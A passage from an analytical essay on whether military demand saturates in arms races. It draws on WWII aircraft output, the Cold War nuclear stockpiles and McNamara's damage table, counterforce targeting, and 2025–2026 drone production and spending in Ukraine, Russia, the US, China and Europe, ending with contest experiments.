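|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | 1.6% |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 5.1% |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 15.9% |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 32.2% |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 36.0% |

The number of aircraft doubled about once a year on average, and their total weight about every nine months. These rates are similar to Binder's for an automated economy, but they apply to one industry that could draw on all the others. Tassava reproduces indices in which 1939 output is 100. In 1943, munitions reached 3,803 and aircraft 2,842, but aluminium reached only 561 and steel 202. The war therefore enlarged basic industry far less than the weapons industries. It also put idle people to work, since unemployment fell from 14.6% of the labour force in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944.

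The car industry had the most capacity that could be converted to military production, but its owners resisted converting it. No company wanted to give up car sales while its competitors kept theirs. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, recounts that the government therefore had to provide new factories and tools. The companies said that only 10% or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, but about 66% were doing war work by June 1942, after the government stopped car production at the end of January. Car sales had averaged 3.3 million a year from 1935 to 1941. In 1943, 139 cars were sold, according to San Jose State University.

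Converting a factory usually took less time than building a new one, but not always. A new aircraft engine plant took about 23 months to reach full production. A converted car engine plant took about as long, because making the special machinery took as long as constructing a new building. New aircraft assembly plants took 31 months on average. Denain and Rivière's estimate of six to ten months for converting a car plant may be too short when the new product is very different from the old one.

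Private firms did not want to build for demand that might soon disappear. In the summer of 1940, aircraft makers refused to sign contracts while Congress debated limits on their profits and how quickly they could write off new plants against tax. Seven weeks after Congress funded 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. The government eventually provided 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants. In this case, demand for arms enlarged industry mainly because the state paid for the factories.

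American industry was short of machine tools until the end of 1942, of aluminium until the summer of 1943, and then of workers. *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, which managed the war economy, described labour as the only really tight resource of that year, because the armed forces had taken so many of the young men whom farms, mines and factories needed.

*The Production Record* attributes most of the growth in aircraft output to new production techniques, but its figures suggest that extra workers mattered more. Between 1940 and 1944, the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold while output by weight grew 45-fold, so output per worker rose less than threefold. If so, automation would remove the most important limit on production, the supply of workers.

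Demand began to fall before the war ended. At the start of 1944 the government planned to buy $68.8 billion of munitions that year. It cut the plan to $65.7 billion by July and $62.1 billion by December, and industry delivered $61.3 billion. Planners made some of these cuts only because output could not grow as fast as they had hoped. But they also cut the aircraft programme because the air forces were losing fewer aircraft than expected. Output of training aircraft fell from 19,939 in 1943 to 7,577 in 1944. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* concludes that the country could have made more munitions in 1944, "but the requirements did not exist".

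The War Production Board, writing about the same year, said that "requirements were unlimited", since an army always wants better equipment. Both statements can be true, because the armed forces had enough training aircraft and patrol vessels but still wanted more long-range bombers, landing craft, heavy trucks and jets. A rich state may therefore have enough of its existing weapons long before it stops wanting better ones. Better weapons need design and testing, which extra factories don't speed up much.

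American demand fell mainly because the United States and its allies were winning. In 1944 they made about three times as many combat munitions as their enemies. When a German counter-offensive that December ended hopes of a quick victory, the American armed forces raised their orders again and planned to buy at least as much in 1945 as in 1944.

Germany increased its aircraft output from 25,527 in 1943 to 39,807 in 1944, while it was losing the war. The aircraft were smaller on average, which partly explains the increase, and their total weight rose by only 23%. Evidently, a large lead can satisfy the stronger side while the weaker side buys all it can, as the contest model also predicts for unequal states. Victory then removed most of the remaining American demand. Employment at the main aircraft contractors fell from 1.23 million in July 1945 to 500,000 in August.

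This was a war, not a peacetime race, so some of the output only replaced weapons the armed forces had lost or used up. The output is good evidence of how much a state can produce in wartime, but weaker evidence of how much it would buy to deter a rival.

### The nuclear build-up

Nuclear warheads are the strongest case for satiation, because the United States stopped adding to its stockpile while the Soviet Union's was still growing. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to about 18,600 in 1960, doubling every 20 months. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) gives its peak as 31,255 in 1967. TIME puts the Soviet stockpile at fewer than 10,000 that year and at 40,159 at its peak in 1986. The American total had fallen to 22,217 by late 1989, according to Pentagon figures quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. Under Richardson's model,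 the Soviet build-up should have led the United States to buy more.

The Soviet peak is uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) put it at just over 40,700. But *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world had more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States then had about 23,000 and the smaller nuclear powers roughly 1,000 between them, which would leave about 46,000 for the Soviet Union. Both figures are well above the American peak.

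Cost doesn't explain why the United States stopped. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study that Stephen Schwartz edited for the Brookings Institution, found that nuclear weapons had accounted for 29% of American military spending since 1940. Total military spending was about 8% of economic output in the 1960s, so that average implies nuclear spending of a little over 2% of output. The country also had the means to make more weapons. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors, because it was making more than it needed.

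The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the military reasoning to Congress in early 1968. His staff had calculated what would happen if different numbers of one-megaton warheads reached Soviet cities.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

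The first 100 warheads would destroy more than half of Soviet industry. The last 800 would destroy almost none, because the large industrial cities would already be in ruins and further warheads would fall on smaller and smaller towns. McNamara thought that the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the population and destroy half of industry would deter any deliberate attack. About 400 delivered warheads would do more than that. He used this reasoning to limit the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, far fewer than the air force had wanted.

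The satiation point for this kind of deterrence depends on how many cities the rival has, not directly on how many warheads it has. The United States would have needed more than 400 warheads, because a Soviet attack would destroy some and others would fail, but its peak stockpile was nearly 80 times that number. Norris attributes the growth to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that superiority would bring security, and too broad an idea of what deterrence required. For example, McNamara's calculation would not justify the army's nuclear artillery shells or the navy's nuclear depth charges.

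Smaller nuclear powers stopped much sooner. Kristensen and Norris estimate that Britain never had more than about 500 warheads and that China had roughly 250 in 2013, nearly half a century after its first test. Britain could count on American protection, but China, which had quarrelled with both superpowers, still kept its arsenal small for decades. This suggests that a government can have enough weapons early on if it wants only to be able to retaliate.

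The Soviet Union kept building partly because it had started far behind, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made its inferiority obvious. Manufacturers also wanted orders, and former Soviet officials interviewed for a 1995 study for the Pentagon recalled that the arms industry had used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Soviet stocks fell after 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the military and the danger of war, and treaties in 1987 and 1991 made cuts easier for both sides.

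The United States also kept competing in some ways while its nuclear stockpile shrank. The stockpile's explosive power had peaked in 1960, because more accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads. After 1967 the United States retired many short-range weapons but put more warheads on its long-range missiles. But competition in quality does not require an ever larger number of weapons, so it would not create the same demand for factories as competition in numbers.

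### When the rival's weapons are the targets

McNamara's table covers only damage to cities and industry. Under a counterforce strategy, a state tries to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival can use them, so every missile the rival builds becomes another target. If one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a missile silo, two have a 91% chance, and a planner might assign two to each silo. A state that faces 1,000 silos then needs 2,000 warheads, and another 1,000 if its rival adds 500 silos. If each missile carries one warhead and both states plan this way, each wants twice as many missiles as the other, so there is no level at which both would stop.

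The United States expanded its list of potential targets while its stockpile was shrinking. According to the strategist Desmond Ball, the list grew from about 25,000 targets in 1974 to 40,000 in 1980. It included military bases and command posts as well as missiles.

But silos alone can't explain such large stockpiles. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Aiming two warheads at each of the other side's launchers would have required about 3,200 American warheads and 2,100 Soviet ones, a small fraction of what either side owned. Counterforce also achieves little against submarines, because extra warheads don't help an attacker who can't find the submarines.

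The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the two sides competed in warheads, much as navies had competed in cruisers after 1922. An attacker then needed fewer missiles, since one missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos. Each side could also add warheads without adding silos for its rival to target.

Counterforce is a serious objection to the idea that demand for weapons reaches satiation when a rival can keep adding targets that an attacker can find. A hundred warheads could destroy much of Soviet industry because it was concentrated in a few cities. If automated factories kept multiplying and spreading out, satiation would come later or not at all, as with the defence of a growing economy against drones.

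### From soldiers to equipment

Armies were replacing people with equipment long before AI. In ten European countries, the share of the population serving in the armed forces rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and then fell. Estimates of medieval armies are rough, but the recent fall also appears in better data for many countries since 1950. Military spending as a share of output has not declined as clearly.

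The likely reason is that wages rise relative to the price of equipment as a country grows richer, so its government buys more equipment for each soldier. The data since 1816 imply that the elasticity of substitution between soldiers and equipment is between 1.15 and 1.24. This elasticity measures how readily governments replace soldiers with equipment, or the reverse, when their relative prices change. If it is 1.2 and soldiers become twice as expensive relative to equipment, a government buys 2.3 times as much equipment per soldier. Its spending on equipment then rises by about 15% relative to spending on soldiers.

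If the elasticity stays above one, the share of people in uniform should fall towards zero as incomes grow, while the arms share levels off, in the contest model at half the fraction of output at stake. This supports the version of the argument in which arms keep a constant share of the economy, rather than the one in which their share keeps rising.

The share of output a state spends on its military also depends on its rivals. Among countries with the same income per person, a country with twice as much total output relative to its opponents spends a share about 7% to 9% smaller.

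AI could let armies replace soldiers much faster. Past equipment still needed crews and mechanics, so it could never fully replace soldiers. Machines that operate and repair themselves would be much closer substitutes for people, so armies would probably adopt them faster than the historical elasticity suggests.

### Which limits automation would remove

Full automation would affect each kind of limit differently.

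| Kind of limit | Example | What automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Human | American labour shortages in 1943 and 1944 | Would remove most of it |
| Fiscal | German naval budgets before 1914 | Would allow more arms at the same tax rate, but might not close the gap with a rival |
| Military | Extra warheads aimed at ruined cities | Would leave it in place unless the rival's targets multiplied |
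| Political | The Washington Naval Treaty | Would leave agreement possible but make cheating harder to detect |

Automation would remove the shortage of people more completely than any other limit. In 1944 the American army and American factories competed for the same young men, and machines that could both fight and build would end that competition. Some shortages of skill would also disappear, because AI could do much of the work of the experienced managers and engineers whom aircraft companies had struggled to find.

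The fiscal limit was partly relative, because it depended on what each country could afford compared with its rival. If Britain and Germany had both been ten times richer, each could have bought ten times as many battleships at the same tax rates. Germany would still have had 26 for every 45 British ones, and its leaders would have had the same reasons to give up the naval race. But there would have been far more ships in total, so automation could greatly increase the number of weapons at which a race stops without changing who wins it. Only a state that automated before its rival could escape the relative limit.

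Military limits apply to particular weapons, not to arms in general. Germany spent more on soldiers when it slowed its spending on battleships, and the United States kept buying aircraft, submarines and better missiles after it had enough warheads. No state in the three cases lost interest in arms as a whole while its rival still seemed dangerous. American demand fell sharply only when the enemy was close to defeat, and Soviet demand fell only when Soviet leaders came to see the rivalry differently. This is good evidence that rivals keep wanting arms of some kind, but it doesn't show that they want to spend an ever larger share of output on them.

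Automation might also weaken a political limit that earlier governments faced. In 1909 German ministers needed parliament to approve taxes, and in 1940 American officials needed manufacturers to sign contracts and workers to stay in their jobs. A state that owned enough robots, mines and power stations could arm without most of this cooperation. If private companies owned the machines and parliaments still controlled taxes, governments would have to bargain for arms much as they did then.

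## Military production and spending today

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The total has risen for eleven years in a row and is the highest SIPRI has recorded. The United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of it.

| | Spending in 2025 (billion dollars) | Change since 2016, after inflation | Arms share in 2016 | Arms share in 2025 |
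|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 84 | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |
| World | 2,887 | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

World military spending as a share of output is now the highest since 2009, SIPRI reports, but it is still low by Cold War standards. If the United States returned to the 8% of output it spent in the 1960s, it would spend another $1.5 trillion a year and raise world military spending by half. Its economy was much smaller then, so a lack of industrial capacity doesn't explain why it spends a smaller share now. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the country approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor.

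China's military spending fits the version of the argument in which arms take a constant share of output. It has risen for 31 years in a row but has stayed at about 1.7% of output for the past decade. It has grown 62% since 2016, a rate at which it doubles about every 13 years. An economy that doubled every year could increase its military spending by 62% in just over eight months without raising the share of output spent on arms.

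Ukraine's arms share of 40% is slightly higher than the American peak in the Second World War. By SIPRI's figures, Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's, and the contest model predicts that the poorer of two rivals will spend the larger share. But Ukraine is at war, so its share is weak evidence of what a state would spend in peacetime. Military budgets everywhere also overstate the demand for factory output, because they include soldiers' pay.

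### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

Arms production has grown fastest in small drones. Pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones using live video from the drone's camera, often straight into the target. These drones reached the front in 2023 as a substitute for scarce artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

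The production figures below come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them* and Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026). The delivery figures come from a statement by the defence minister, as reported in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025).

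| Year | Drones of all kinds made in Ukraine | FPV drones the armed forces obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2.2 million | about 1.2 million |
| 2025 | more than 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | more than 7 million (target) | |

Output therefore doubled in about 14 months, and the target for 2026 implies a similar pace. That pace is within the range that Denain and Rivière expect for robots after a surge in demand. Other counts differ. Vision of Humanity, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts Ukraine's 2025 output at nearly five million.

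A state at war may want almost any number of weapons, but factories can only fill orders that someone pays for. Ukraine could make more drones than it has the money to buy. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2025 that the country could make about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money, Janes reported. It made about half that number in 2025. Zelensky has since put capacity at 10 million a year, with plans to double it, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that the Defence Ministry says it needs $120 billion for its strategy in 2026 and expects its own budget and European Union loans to cover only half.

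FPV drones are also cheap, typically a few hundred dollars each. At $500 apiece, the 3 million that Ukraine's forces obtained in 2025 would have cost $1.5 billion, less than 2% of the country's military spending. So even a huge number of weapons can place a fairly small demand on industry. Long-range drones and missiles cost much more. *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, estimates that the country's arms makers could produce $55 billion of weapons in 2026, including $25 billion of long-range strike weapons.

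Russian output is harder to measure because the government keeps most of its defence budget secret. SIPRI estimates that the classified share grew from 73% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. As its invasion of Ukraine became a war of attrition, Russia began buying large numbers of cheaper weapons. Its growing use of drones has partly made up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it has lost.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russia's drones. Sanctions have also forced Russia to buy some parts through other countries at higher prices. In June 2025, Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Ukrainian production no longer depended on foreign suppliers, including China (Ukrinform, *Minister Umerov*). That is doubtful for the whole supply chain, since Vision of Humanity reports that China makes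 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors. If China stopped supplying both sides, drone output could fall steeply however much either government wanted to buy.

Neither Ukraine's nor Russia's drone industry is close to full automation. More than 160 firms make FPV drones in Ukraine, from large factories to small specialists. In Russia, the special economic zone at Alabuga makes long-range attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Kempkey and colleagues report that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers there. This suggests that labour limits production at Alabuga much as it limited American factories in 1944.

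### Drones used and drones held

Annual output is a poor guide to the size of an arsenal, because armies use most of these drones soon after they receive them. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), an essay that urges Western governments to build far more drones, reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or roughly 300,000 to 600,000 a month. It also cites more than 800,000 successful strikes in 2025, about one for every five drones made, and hits on 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026. These strike figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to make the campaign look successful.

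The number of drones an army has in stock depends on how long each one waits before use. If Ukraine makes 20,000 a day and the average drone is used 30 days after leaving the factory, the army holds about 600,000, even though it receives more than 7 million a year. A peacetime army that bought 7 million a year and used none would have a far larger arsenal after two years, if the older drones still worked against the enemy.

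Each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's drones. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and ordinary FPV drones are highly vulnerable to it (Späth 2026, *The Great AI Game*). Ukrainian makers responded with drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, and with software that can follow a target after the link fails. Russia's Lancet and V2U attack drones carry Nvidia chips that let them recognise targets on their own. Ferguson reports that product cycles now last only weeks.

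Attackers also force defenders to buy new equipment. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, and air defence crews have often fired them at much cheaper Shahed drones, EurAsian Times reports. Ukraine therefore developed small drones that chase and destroy other drones, and made 100,000 in 2025. By December, its procurement agency was delivering nearly 950 a day, according to the Odessa Journal's *Ukraine produces nearly 950 interceptor drones daily*.

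The government says these interceptors are more than 60% effective. If each independently had a 60% chance of destroying its target, a defender would need three interceptors per attacking drone to stop about 94% of the drones. Defending with cheap interceptors can therefore still require more machines than attacking does, although it greatly reduces the cost of each interceptor.

Rapid obsolescence sustains demand for drones but also limits how many are worth storing. If every design became useless after three months, a state that made 600,000 drones a month could never have more than 1.8 million useful ones, even if it used none. It would have to keep buying drones to maintain that stock, which would grow only if monthly production rose. This gives governments another reason to build factories first and make most of their weapons only when war seems close.

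### American purchases

By September 2026 the US Army had about 10,000 small, single-use attack drones and was waiting for 30,000 more, according to The Jerusalem Post. Ukraine uses 10,000 in a day or less. The US Army expects to buy at least a million within two to three years, which would last 50 to 100 days at Ukraine's rate of use.

American drone companies lack the experience and capacity to make parts in such quantities, so the Pentagon has approached car makers. *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026) recounts a November Wall Street Journal report that General Motors and Ford might supply parts but would not assemble complete drones. The parts could include engines and sensors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*. *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles* (Gomes, 2026) reports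 that Ford confirmed it had discussed vehicles and other defence products with the Pentagon. Nobody had signed a drone deal by late November.

The car makers worry about low profits, damage to their reputations and having no guarantee that orders will continue. American aircraft makers had similar doubts about demand in 1940. To attract bidders, the Pentagon has combined the drone programmes of several armed services into larger potential contracts. The car makers evidently don't expect military demand to be unlimited, or at least don't trust the government to keep paying for it.

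The Pentagon estimates that the military drone market could reach $30 billion. Even if the United States spent that much every year, it would be about 3% of the country's military spending and 0.1% of its output. Car plants already use many industrial robots but still employ large workforces, so drone orders on this scale would not require the self-reproducing industry that Binder describes. They would mostly use spare capacity in existing supply chains.

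The U.S. government is also changing how its forces buy and use drones. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). The command is to combine the armed services' separate drone efforts and speed up their purchases. Each service will also create its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

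The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, although according to the memo the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. Under the memo, the command is to build drones quickly and cheaply enough to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the United States should spend less on its weapons than the enemy loses to them or spends on stopping them.

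### How smaller wars create orders elsewhere

Hegseth justified the new command partly by what Ukraine had learned about adapting quickly, an example of what Kempkey and colleagues call a demand signal. In their August 2026 paper, they argue that wars outside the great powers can speed up competition among those powers. Armies test new weapons in combat, other states see the results, and governments far from the fighting move money into drones, defences against drones and AI systems for command.

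Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea already exchange battlefield lessons and parts. It is less clear how much the wars add to great-power arms spending, since states might have bought many of the same systems anyway in ordinary modernisation. The American programmes suggest that the war in Ukraine has changed what the Pentagon buys. But total American military spending fell in the same period, so demand from the war may shift money from older weapons to drones instead of raising the share spent on arms.

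### Chinese factories and European budgets

China probably has the most industry that it could convert to making drones and military robots. Ferguson reports that China is expected to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, but this figure does not separate military drones from the civilian ones that Chinese firms sell worldwide. Chinese companies have flown more than 30,000 coordinated drones in a single display. Such displays are better evidence of manufacturing and basic control than of military skill, because following a planned route over a city is much easier than fighting through jamming.

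Chinese factories are also automating faster than American ones. They installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed 32,200 and German ones about 27,000, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of an article by Andreas Urbanski for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation. Chinese firms made nearly 90% of the humanoid robots sold in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, while American makers together sold fewer than 500.

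Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines or carry supplies, but robots that fight would use many of the same batteries, sensors and motors as civilian robots, so civilian production would help China to arm quickly. China's lead in robots is not evidence of unlimited military demand, however, because the country's arms share has stayed flat during this industrial expansion and its factories have had many civilian reasons to buy robots, including a workforce that forecasters expect to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050.

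Robots can't yet replace most workers. Vision of Humanity cites a Stanford University finding that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in fixed positions, and people still do much of the maintenance, inspection and awkward assembly. China may have an early advantage in an industrial explosion, but human labour still limits how much its factories can produce.

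Rivalry has had a clearer effect on budgets in Europe. SIPRI found that military spending in central and western Europe rose by 16% in 2025, to $580 billion. Spending rose by 23% in Poland, 49% in Norway and 50% in Spain. Germany's military spending passed 2% of GDP for the first time since 1990, and the government has pledged to reach 3.5% by 2029.

In 2025, Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its constitutional limit on government borrowing. Before the First World War, the German government had to abandon its naval race partly because parliament would not approve enough taxes. Political limits on arms spending can therefore weaken quickly when a rival seems dangerous, without any change in technology.

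Germany plans to raise its military spending from 2.3% to 3.5% of GDP. If its economy stayed the same size, spending would rise by about half and then level off unless the government chose a new target. Some of the money will go to civilian manufacturers. Chilton reports that Renault has agreed to build drones with the French arms company Thales, and that Daimler Truck has set up a military division. European governments also need soldiers, and Germany has struggled to find volunteers for a planned force of 260,000, so its rearmament is not yet an example of machines replacing human labour.

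### Whether cheap weapons can defeat sophisticated ones

The number of weapons that states want depends on whether a large cheap force can defeat a small expensive one. A RAND report on this question, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), concludes that the United States should look for ways to use AI in forces that rely on mass.

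Its main example, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts, is an air battle between 300 excellent autonomous fighters and 950 simpler ones. Each excellent fighter is nine times as lethal as a simple one. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is

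S = qN<sup>2</sup>

Here q is the lethality of each aircraft and N is the number of aircraft. N is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The excellent fighters have a strength of 9 × 300<sup>2</sup> = 810,000. The simple ones have a strength of 950<sup>2</sup> = 902,500, so they would win with about 300 aircraft surviving.

A threefold advantage in numbers offsets a ninefold advantage in quality. The RAND researchers took the ninefold figure from a comparison between Germany's Me 262 jet fighter and the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and think the gap between advanced rivals can't get much larger. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so three of the robots would cost about a third less than one J-20. In the past, the side that relied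 on numbers had to spend more in total, but with autonomous aircraft it might spend less.

This result depends on both sides being able to concentrate their fire. If the aircraft met one at a time, strength would be q × N, and the excellent fighters would win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950. Actual battles fall somewhere between these cases, because aircraft have to find each other and many weapons can't reach the enemy at once. AI might also improve expensive aircraft more than cheap ones. Kempkey and colleagues note that the RAND researchers themselves expect sophisticated weapons to remain useful.

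If the square law is roughly right, a state that doubles its numbers becomes four times as strong, which strengthens the case that states will want large quantities of arms. States with the most factories would also have an advantage. But the law doesn't show that total military spending must rise. A government could use cheap robots to get the same strength for less money, especially if its rival did not respond.

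Drones can also reduce the value of other weapons. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that armies need mass to take and hold ground, but massed forces are easy targets on a battlefield full of cheap drones. Troops have to spread out, gather briefly to attack and spread out again. An army that bought more drones might therefore want fewer tanks, and building more tanks would not solve its problem.

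### What limits the use of more weapons

Armies can only use as many weapons as their people and command systems can handle. The army officer in charge of the American drone programme told reporters that the service's smallest units were short of qualified pilots. An article in The Jerusalem Post, whose author promotes a company's drone control software, describes a platoon that receives new drones but no additional trained operators, so some of the drones never leave their cases.

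More money is not always enough for armed forces to make good use of drones. Ukraine's defence minister acknowledged in 2025 that some brigades could not spend their drone funds effectively. The ministry responded with an online marketplace where brigades choose drones and the procurement agency pays for them. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) found that the American armed forces would also have to change their training, organisation, leadership and facilities to make full use of drones.

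If an army uses 20,000 drones a day and each crew can fly five, it needs 4,000 crews on duty. If factories made a hundred times as many drones, the army would need 400,000 crews, more than most countries could train. Production on the scale of an industrial explosion would therefore have limited military use unless the weapons also became largely autonomous. One person has already controlled more than 200 drones in a demonstration, according to Vision of Humanity, but enemy jamming and deception would make this much harder in a war.

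The machines also need information about where to go. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the most important change in Ukraine is the network that connects drones, sensors, software and commanders. Without one, extra drones may search the same area twice or attack targets that another unit has already destroyed.

AI is easing the limit that the number of targets places on demand for weapons. Späth reports that an American targeting team of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other intelligence, matched the performance of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 war in Iraq. The system later helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Soviet Union had a limited number of cities for American warheads to hit, but an army that can find hundreds of small targets every day will need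 many more weapons before it runs out of targets. People have little time to check so many targets, so some may be wrongly chosen.

Storage could limit purchases too. The RAND researchers suggest that armies could treat autonomous aircraft more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them only occasionally. This would work for designs that stay useful, but Ukrainian experience suggests that small drones may become obsolete within weeks or months. New software could keep some older drones useful, but it can't add an optical fibre or a better sensor. Large stocks therefore make more sense for aircraft with replaceable parts, or for simple weapons such as artillery shells, than for the latest FPV drones.

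### Whether states are in an arms race

Some scholars deny that competition in military AI is an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues summarise the defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2021 argument that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that rivals can count, and that military spending on it was growing far more slowly than spending does in a true arms race. Scharre thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma.

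This is a good objection to calling every investment in AI part of a race, but it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the mass use of drones. It also does little to weaken the claim that rivals could create lasting demand for arms, since states in a security dilemma still buy weapons because of what their rivals might do. The slow growth that Scharre observed weakens that claim more, because it suggests that this motive has not usually led states to spend as much as they could.

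Späth argues that AI competition is two contests. Most states can't control every part of the supply chain for advanced AI and don't need to, because they can use models that others have released. For the United States and China, however, Späth thinks that having the best models, the most computing power and the most skilled people could decide who dominates the world. This argues against a single race among all states, but it is compatible with a race between the United States and China, the two states that would matter most in an industrial explosion.

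RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the US–China contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Another RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), adds that a country could win the initial sprint and still do worse in the long run if accidents and misuse harm it too much. If these papers are right, a government might do better to spend on civilian adoption and safety than on an early stock of AI weapons. But that spending could also increase its capacity to make arms later, and a rival might respond to that.

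The evidence that rivals are arming in response to each other differs by region. European governments are clearly arming because of Russia. In Asia, SIPRI links Japan's build-up to China and North Korea, and Taiwan raised its spending by 14% in 2025 as Chinese military exercises around the island became more complex. Budgets alone provide weaker evidence of an arms race between the United States and China, because American spending has grown slowly since 2016 and China's has only kept pace with its economy. Both could still be racing in particular technologies while their total spending changed little.

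In November 2025, 156 states voted for a United Nations resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

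The Geneva decision sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons a state may make or own. Rules on human control could still reduce demand, because an army that needed a person to approve each attack could use only as many weapons as its people could supervise. But such rules would not restrict production capacity that could be converted to military use.

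## Experiments with people and AI models in competitive games

Military budgets don't show why governments buy what they do, because a rival's arms, the state of the economy and domestic politics all change at once. In a game, experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. But the players are usually students or language models, and the students risk only an hour's earnings, far less than a government risks in an arms race.

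### Surveys about having more than others

In a survey published in 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two incomes. They could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income.

Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, asked about more kinds of goods, from restaurant meals to playgrounds. According to the results quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, people made positional choices more often for public goods than for private ones, and health and safety were among the things for which position mattered least. Other surveys have found that people care more about their position in houses and cars than in public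 goods, so the evidence on public goods is mixed.

Answers about playgrounds are weak evidence of what people want from national defence. It would be better to ask whether they would prefer their country to have 1,000 missiles while a rival has 500, or 2,000 while the rival has 4,000. Most people would probably choose the first, but perhaps only because it would make them safer. If people mainly want to be safe, and don't mind whether others are safer, they want more arms than a rival only as a means to safety. Demand for arms could then fall if defence became cheap or a rival became friendly, whereas it would not fall for those reasons if people enjoyed military superiority for its own sake.

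### Overspending in contests

A typical experiment uses the contest model with a fixed prize and m = 1, so each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Two players competing for a prize of 100 should each spend 25.

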